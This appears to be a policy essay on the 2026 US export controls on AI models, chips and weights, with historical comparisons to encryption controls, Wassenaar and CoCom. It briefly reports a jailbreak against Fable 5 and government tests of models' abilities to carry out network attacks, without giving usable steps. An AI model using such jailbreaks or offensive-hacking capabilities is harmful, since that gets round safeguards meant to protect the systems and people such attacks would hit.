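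On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either of two Anthropic models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

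As far as outsiders know, the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials about a method that gave users access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had seen evidence of only a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

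On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic as saying that the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no exemption to users of Fable 5.

A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July after agreeing to additional safeguards.

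In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody takes the reversal as a sign of how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is at best part of the explanation, because the alternative Anthropic named, GPT-5.5, was another American model, and Washington could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter. The government may also have lifted the restriction because it got the safeguards it wanted. Foreign availability would be a convincing explanation if customers had moved to suppliers beyond Washington's reach, but eighteen days was too short to find out whether they would.

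### From exporting a file to giving access

When a customer in Canada uses Fable 5, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the customer sends questions and receives answers over the network. ECCN 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, covered transfers of the weights but did not make answering questions an export. BIS therefore could not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 by enforcing that control.

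| | Rule of January 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it controlled | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Two named models |
| Using a model over a network | No licence | Licence for every foreign person |
| Companies in close allies | Could receive weights without an individual licence | Licence |
| Foreign staff of US companies | Regular employees exempt | Licence |
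| Time in force | Never enforced | 18 days |

The letter depended on two legal steps that BIS had not taken before. One was to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item, apparently for the first time, although the Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A design for a missile engine clearly qualifies. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify the items that Fable and Mythos were necessary to develop, produce or use.

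The other step was to treat access as an export. Companies had relied on earlier BIS advisory opinions, under which use over a network is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The pending House bill on remote access would give BIS new power over such services, which suggests that many members of Congress thought BIS lacked it. In November 2026, BIS took a legally safer approach to rented chips by controlling the export of the chips, so it did not have to argue that renting one was an export.

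The letter cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence agencies. But it knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner.

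Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Such letters often come before a public rule. A letter about one buyer works well as a stopgap because the exporter knows who the buyer is and can cancel the order, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and didn't know their nationalities.

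An American company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement within weeks, which left a court little time to rule on it.

An ordinary export licence can involve more officials than this decision did. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. Nobody has shown that this dispute motivated the letter, but secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

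Washington reinterpreted an existing control, as it had in its drone decisions of 2020 and 2025, but this time it tightened the control instead of loosening it. Governments usually find it harder to tighten controls alone because their exporters lose orders to foreign competitors. Anthropic's main competitors were also American, so Washington had more freedom to act. It still had to consider customers abroad, who had just learned that they could lose a service overnight.

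### The reaction among allies

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The researchers, at the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence because such models can find software flaws before an attacker does. They cite a British finding that, within eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. A government that depends on foreign models for its defence could lose them just when it needs them.

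The Diffusion Rule had put Britain among the countries whose companies could receive model weights, but under the June letter a British official could not even query Fable 5. The partial exemption of 26 June seems to have gone to American organisations, so most allied users had to wait until July for access. They fared worse than the drone buyers Washington refused. Jordan never received its Predators, but the United States did not switch off drones that the Jordanian air force was already flying.

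Most allies cannot realistically build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training them has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for such models. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers where they can, pool resources with neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

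The last suggestion could send American allies to Chinese suppliers, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Buyers who were refused American drones made a similar move a decade earlier. But a downloaded model has an advantage over an imported drone, because the supplier can stop publishing new versions but can't withdraw the copy the buyer already has.

### Licensing in practice

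On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government the model's capabilities and was limiting the release at the government's request. It had also shared the partners' names with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

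These events led critics to say that the United States now licenses powerful AI models in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case, arguing that the steps together amount to a licensing system even though no single step created one. The government decides what standards a new model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to expect consequences if it refused.

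The executive order of 2 June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework through which developers may submit unreleased models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

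The critics include both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary system of licensing or pre-approval, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

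"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since its developer waited for the government's permission to release it. It is less clear that the government has a lasting system. A drone exporter can look up the item on a list, apply for a licence and expect officials to follow a published policy, even if that policy leaves them wide discretion. AI developers have no published rules on when they must wait or on what grounds officials might refuse. The arrangement also depends on companies believing the Commerce Department would send another letter, and on courts not ruling that it lacks the power to send one. A new administration could abandon the practice without repealing anything.

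The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is mostly about how the government should use such a power rather than whether it should have one.

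### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures applied to developers that control access to their models. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer control access to it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, which do not include published weights.

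The value of controlling closed models therefore depends heavily on how far behind the open models are. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. If these gaps persist, a foreign buyer who can't get the best closed model can download something about as good within three to seven months. Jordan, by comparison, waited about two years for its Chinese drones.

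A few months' lag can still matter a good deal for the most dangerous abilities. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
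| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards. The comparison shows why Washington might want to keep a closed model from foreign intelligence agencies, even if it can do so for only half a year. But such a control would not prevent automated hacking, because Kimi K3 completed one full attack and its successor is better.

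Measurements against public models understate what a thief might gain, because developers have stronger models that they haven't released. Stealing the weights of one of these could put a foreign government further ahead than any model it can download. Protecting unreleased weights from theft may therefore delay competitors more than controlling sales, although American companies rarely sell the weights of their best models.

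The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Moonshot still publishes its weights, but it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web. The Chinese government could reduce the supply far more than individual companies can by forbidding publication above some level of capability, and it might want to if it came to see open models as a threat to its own security. An American control on closed weights would then stay effective for longer, though people would still have the open models they had already downloaded.

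### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Governments have tried before to control the export of something that anyone can copy. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a State Department licence to export it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

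The rules treated printed books differently from software, so supporters of PGP printed its source code and exported the books legally. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild a later version of the program. By then the United States had already lost control of the technology, because mathematicians had published the main methods and programmers in other countries could write their own software.

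Officials also relied on a technical threshold. They let companies export mass-market software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore sold a version with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the export version in about eight days, using some 120 computers.

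In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. The same question could arise for model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech regardless. The argument for protecting weights is probably weaker than the one for source code, because source code expresses ideas that other programmers can read, while weights are a long list of numbers that even a model's developers only partly understand.

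For years, the encryption controls left many ordinary users outside the United States with weaker browser encryption than Americans had. But people with a strong reason to hide their messages could get PGP, and theirs were the messages American intelligence agencies most wanted to read.

Weights are harder to copy than PGP, though size is only a small part of the reason. PGP fitted on a floppy disk. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, or roughly a million floppy disks. A connection of one gigabit per second can still transfer that much in just over three hours. Size is more of an obstacle to a thief who has to copy the file slowly to avoid notice. At one megabit per second, the theft would take about 130 days.

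Secrecy is a bigger difference between model weights and encryption software. A competent programmer in 1995 could write strong encryption software from a textbook, but nobody can reconstruct the weights of Mythos 5 from published research. A competitor has to steal them, imitate the model by training on its outputs, or train its own model with a great deal of compute. The supply of closed weights therefore depends on a few developers, which was never true of encryption. Export controls keep this advantage only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model.

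The third difference is the chips needed to run a large model. Anyone with a home computer could run PGP. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing 1.4 terabytes of weights takes ten of them, and in practice an operator would use two servers with eight chips each. Smuggled servers have cost roughly $400,000 each in China, so two would cost about $800,000 before electricity. An intelligence agency can easily pay this, but most criminals can't, and serving millions of users would take many thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely someone uses a large model even after its weights have leaked.

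Smaller models weaken this last barrier. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on his laptop. Models of this size are well behind the best ones, but as training methods improve, more of the work that now requires a data centre will run on machines that no export control covers.

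## 2023 to 2026: attempts to share AI controls between countries

The United States writes its own rules for AI chips and model weights, but other countries largely determine how well those rules work. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print their circuits, and a Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in Indonesia. Governments have tried to coordinate both through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the general export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and through smaller groups where Russia can't veto decisions.

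### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee that tried to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and the new arrangement dates from 1996. It names no target and includes Russia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as essentially a forum for exchanging information. Members agree on common control lists, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Under the MTCR, members are at least supposed to presume refusal for the most dangerous items. Wassenaar has no such presumption, so a member can approve the sale of a listed machine without reinterpreting the rules.

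Changing the lists requires consensus among all 42 members. They have failed to agree on several additions, which SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes to a Russian veto. Russia has also blocked Montenegro from joining, though Montenegro meets all the conditions according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members can't easily expel Russia because it would have to vote for its own removal, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024).

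Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement continued their routine work in 2025, updating entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removing some temperature sensors, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). None of the updates named in the statement concerns AI chips or the machines that make them. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

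Even without Russia, Wassenaar would be an awkward forum for controlling AI chips because Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are not members. The last three are countries where Chinese companies have rented chips or through which servers have reached China.

### Chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan

The United States therefore went directly to the countries that make the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has withheld permission to sell them to China since 2019. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict exports further. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands did the same on 1 September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which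 are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet machines.

These rules came nine to eleven months after the American rules of October 2022. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese companies stockpiled deep ultraviolet machines in the meantime. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC then used machines of this type to make Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan was enthusiastic. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". Japan avoided naming China in its rules and resisted when the United States wanted to extend them to chemicals, a major Japanese export. American officials also asked ASML to stop servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers, which would have required the company to break its contracts. South Korean companies cut their exports of advanced chips to comply with American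 rules, but as of 2025 their government had not passed controls of its own.

The United States could put pressure on its allies by extending its export rules to their products. Those rules normally cover a foreign product only if American parts exceed a set share of its value. In October 2023 the United States lowered that share to zero for certain advanced lithography machines, so a single American part could bring a Dutch sale under American control. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licensing to two older ASML models that the American rule had covered, which moved the licensing decisions from the American government to the Dutch one. When the United States claimed authority over more foreign equipment that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan but not from South Korea or Taiwan. An ally that matches American controls can thus keep the power to license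 its own companies' exports.

This arrangement seems to have worked better than anything agreed at Wassenaar, since the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck for China. But it puts much more pressure on the allies than on the United States. In January 2026 Washington made Nvidia's H200 eligible for sale to China without needing Dutch or Japanese consent. The Dutch government could reasonably object to ASML giving up Chinese orders while Nvidia takes them.

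### Matching national lists

Other governments have used a similar method for items that Russia blocks. Experts at Wassenaar draft a technical description of an item, such as a quantum computer. When Russia vetoes it, the governments that supported it put much the same description into their own law. Spain, Britain, France, Canada and Japan all added such controls in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, a growing number of states and the European Union had done so, according to SIPRI.

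Since September 2024, American companies have been able to ship some of the new items without an individual licence to countries whose controls BIS considers equivalent to US ones. A country that dropped its controls could lose this treatment, so it has an incentive to keep them that the MTCR never offered.

Matching national control lists avoids the veto but creates no common rule. A government can relax its own entry, or approve more sales under it, without asking the others. The United States can discipline another country by ending its licence-free trade, but the others have no comparable way to discipline the United States. The lists can also diverge as each government amends its own, leaving exporters to work out which version applies.

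### Pax Silica

The newest grouping is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Ten more signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at its June 2026 summit, bringing the total to 24 (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). Taiwan took part without signing (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026).

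The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly about investment and trade. On export controls, it recognises the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. Each government therefore keeps its own policy, and the declaration contains no common control list, voting procedure or duty to refuse a sale. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the original text, which included a passage recalling President Trump's call for American leadership. A later version omits it, which may have made it easier for European governments to sign.

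On 15 November 2026, ten members went somewhat further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on shared definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and on five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The declaration bans no exports and creates no treaty-like obligations. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week.

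Governments seem more willing to promote AI together than to restrict it. Ten countries first signed the declaration on protecting technology, while 35 signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity at the June summit, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

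Membership does not exempt a country from new US controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the United States released the rule that made it one of five countries newly subject to licensing for advanced chips. The working groups may eventually produce common controls, which require shared definitions first. So far, Pax Silica has no rule that would stop a member from making a sale.

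### What happened to CoCom

CoCom is the closest precedent for allies jointly withholding technology from a rival great power. It never had a treaty, but it met regularly in Paris, and its decisions applied to every member at once. It was also stricter about sales than the MTCR. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception and show that the item was no longer militarily important or was unlikely to reach the military.

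Lind and Mastanduno find that the exceptions gradually weakened the rule. There were thousands of exceptions every year during the détente of the 1970s. As the United States requested more exceptions for its own companies, other members did too. The Nixon administration let one American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

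Some companies sold without permission. Toshiba Machine of Japan refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones in violation of the rules. It then sold its own machines together with the Norwegian state company Kongsberg, and a Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba's refusal had become pointless once the French were selling, just as country A's refusal gains little when country B delivers.

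The controls also spread to more goods. In 1976 an influential American report recommended controlling the know-how behind products rather than the products, and the Defense Department drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of technology. Know-how is much harder to divide into civilian and military uses than a finished machine. In the 1980s the department still insisted on controls for personal computers that, as The Economist put it, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places". Presidents added further controls to punish Soviet behaviour, which allies regarded as a misuse of CoCom.

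The worst dispute followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of President Reagan, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

Meanwhile the Soviet Union obtained much of the foreign technology it wanted. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire it. The US Defense Department calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to copy and spread new technology held the country back more than CoCom did.

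Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to fare worse than CoCom's did. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals, and its companies are much better than Soviet ones at learning from foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno therefore oppose the formal successor to CoCom that Wolf and Weinstein proposed in 2022. A formal group would force allies to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and South Korea might decline to join. Wolf and Weinstein also wanted their group to address human rights and economic security, which Lind and Mastanduno think would broaden the controls until the members no longer agreed on them.

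### Does CoCom's record count against a successor?

The best reply to Lind and Mastanduno is that a leaky control can be worth having if its purpose is to delay a rival, and their own evidence supports this. They cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had an interest in a favourable figure, but the economist Philip Hanson also concluded that the embargo probably delayed Soviet military development. A two-year delay would be very valuable in AI, where the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed ones.

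DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, one of their main examples of Chinese adaptation, is also weaker evidence that export controls were failing than they suggest. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The episode shows that BIS set its first thresholds badly, but it is much weaker evidence of what a well-designed control could do.

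Some of the problems they describe also come from the lack of a formal body. CoCom's members changed their lists together, but in 2022 and 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands acted one after another, and China stockpiled machines in between. A standing committee of those three governments could have prepared the rules in private and announced them on the same day. It could have controlled lithography machines without South Korea.

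Lind and Mastanduno's warning that controls would keep growing has been only half right so far. The United States expanded its controls in 2023, 2024 and November 2026. But in August 2025 it allowed sales of the H20 again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals, and it later allowed sales of the H200. These decisions to allow sales resemble the exceptions of the 1970s more than the long lists of the 1980s. They support Lind and Mastanduno's more general concern that governments rarely keep security controls separate from their other aims.

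### Three designs for a lasting regime

Proposals for stronger cooperation differ mainly in how many countries they need and how much they rely on trust. The table briefly compares three designs, which an agreement could combine.

| | Suppliers' agreement | Global compute regime | Verification in hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must join | The few countries that make advanced chips and equipment | All countries with large data centres or chip factories, including China | Chip companies and the governments that regulate them |
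| How thresholds change | Members negotiate | An expert panel revises them | Governments issue new licences to the chips |
| Who checks compliance | National export agencies | Auditors, using a register of chips | The chip, with inspectors looking for tampering |
| What a member gains by staying | Orders don't go to another member | Evidence that rivals are also holding back | Working chips and less intrusive inspections |

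From 2018 to 2020 the United States wanted to sell large drones, the other MTCR members would not amend the rule, and the United States reinterpreted it. This history suggests testing each design by asking whether the same thing would happen under it.

### A suppliers' agreement

A suppliers' agreement would turn the present understandings between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands into a standing group, probably joined by Taiwan, South Korea and Germany. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a related proposal by Haydn Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A chip agreement could offer buyers a reliable supply if they let inspectors check where the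 chips are.

A group with a narrower purpose could also include China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all major powers have an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they cooperate over uranium. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. China would have a reason to join this agreement, but the agreement wouldn't restrict China's own access to chips.

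The agreement would probably stop the Netherlands from selling a machine over the others' objections, because the United States can use its extraterritorial rules. It probably wouldn't stop the United States, which can easily loosen its own controls, as it did in January 2026 when it replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review.

The allies have some control over the production of American chips that they never had over the Reaper's. An H200 needs a factory in Taiwan, Dutch lithography machines and advanced memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Any of the three governments could in theory block its country's contribution to chips bound for China, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection and would be very unlikely to try.

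If a group of six let any four members change a threshold, a single country could no longer block an amendment that most members wanted. If Ford was right that many MTCR members supported the American drone proposal, a rule like this might have produced a common speed limit of 700 km/h instead of a unilateral one of 800 km/h. The rule would not restrain a powerful member that lost the vote, because that government could still leave or ignore the result.

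### A global compute regime with licences

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious system called a Compute Pause Button. It is meant to stop anyone, including the countries that make the chips, from training AI models above a dangerous level. Governments would license access to large amounts of compute, limit chip production and track chips in a global register. Data centres would verify their customers' identities. Chips might stop working once they reached a limit, or unless they received a new licence.

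The proposal separates setting the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, much as a tax code sets the rate, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the accounts. Each part depends on the others. For example, an inspector who finds an unregistered data centre achieves little if nobody has the authority to close it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that often appear in regulatory proposals, a limit of 10²⁵ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. About 100,000 H100s would reach the second figure. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in less than three days. Monthly inspections would therefore come much too late, and the system would need continuous monitoring or chips that enforce the limit themselves.

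An expert panel would lower the threshold as training methods improved, using tests of existing models to find out when developers could get the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, if the panel met only once a year, the threshold would be six times too high by the next meeting. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to act quickly, and point out that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI law without a full vote of Parliament.

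The Commission's decisions bind governments that have already accepted EU law and its courts. A global panel would have no such authority over the United States or China. If the panel refused to let either country train a larger model, that country could leave the regime and keep its chips, data centres and engineers. The other members could cut off its supplies. That would hurt the United States, which relies on Taiwanese factories, but would be a weak threat against China unless the regime had first allowed it to buy advanced chips. Keeping China in a global regime may therefore require selling it chips under supervision, which is nearly the opposite of the aim of American controls.

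Fear of a shared catastrophe would be the strongest reason to stay. In the earlier example of three suppliers, no country gained by selling first once the harm to its own security outweighed its profit. Governments would have a similar reason to hold back if they came to believe a rival's training run could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including the country that started it. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that this political will may not exist yet.

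Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could also deter one another outside any agreement. A country that sought AI dominance would risk cyberattacks or even physical attacks on its data centres. This would give states a way to respond when a major power refuses to comply, which the MTCR never did. But rivals would have to judge correctly when a project has become dangerous, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

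### Verification built into chips

Verification hardware could support either kind of agreement. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

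Counting operations inside the chip would be more reliable. In one design, thousands of small security blocks each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new cryptographically signed licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect, but an attacker would need to defeat only that one processor.

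The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed its counters to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them. Ansari thinks it would be enough for inspectors to reliably detect that someone had opened or altered a chip, much as nuclear inspectors use seals to detect tampering, and that an absolute guarantee against tampering is the wrong standard.

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they began at the end of 2026, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, though chips already in data centres would not have it. By then Huawei and others might be making enough advanced chips to supply countries that don't want meters,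 so without China's participation, metering would miss a growing part of the market.

Licensed chips could let other governments veto a major member's sales, and not merely the text of an agreement. If the American government alone could sign the licences, it could approve any customer it liked, as it did with drones. If every chip instead needed signatures from three of five governments, the United States could still ship an H200 to Shanghai, but the chip would stop working unless two other governments agreed.

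Washington would have to accept this limit on its own power, and the same mechanism would let three governments shut down another member's data centres. After the June 2026 directive cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models without warning, allies would want firm guarantees against such a shutdown. An American company could also design a version of the chip without the lock. The company would still need a factory to make it, so the other members' veto would depend on whether Taiwan refused the order.

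## Which causes of the drone erosion are present for chips and weights

Shared AI controls with real force would take years to build, and some commentators think the drone record already shows the effort is a mistake. James Lewis makes the most direct case in an essay for the think tank CEPA, arguing that since the 1980s American officials have repeatedly underestimated how well other countries can find substitutes for goods the United States won't sell. He says the refusals hurt American companies and did little to hold back opponents' militaries.

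Drones are one of Lewis's six examples. The United States denied Turkey's requests for drones, and Turkey built an industry whose drones are cheaper and, many observers think, better. Lewis concludes that American refusals "created powerful competitors in Turkey, Israel, and China". Commercial satellites are another example. When the United States blocked exports to China of European satellites with American components, the European Union subsidised its own component makers. Foreign manufacturers then advertised their satellites as not subject to American arms export rules.

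Lewis's closest precedent for AI chips is the American limit on computer exports in the 1990s, which officials set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Buyers could get around it by linking several weaker chips that fell below the limit. Chips also improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limit to match what foreign companies sold. Lewis thinks these controls encouraged China to invest in a chip industry that now ranks third in the world. In *H200*, a version he republished during the debate over selling that chip to China, he predicted a similar outcome for the AI Diffusion Rule and advised the United States to capture the market instead.

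The drone example is weaker than Lewis suggests, since American refusals don't explain why Israel and China developed armed drones and at most sped up Turkey's work on them. The satellite example is more convincing, because European companies had been buying American components and stopped. But a list of failures can't show how often controls fail. Lewis mentions one success, with the designs for military jet engine components. He also accepts that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but he doesn't think the effect is large enough to justify the cost.

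RAND researchers took a milder view in a February 2026 report on AI and drones. According to a summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), they found that the United States no longer has a technological monopoly, so overly strict controls could weaken American industry and push partners towards Chinese suppliers. They recommended more money and technical expertise for BIS, and controls on specialised military training data rather than on hardware available everywhere.

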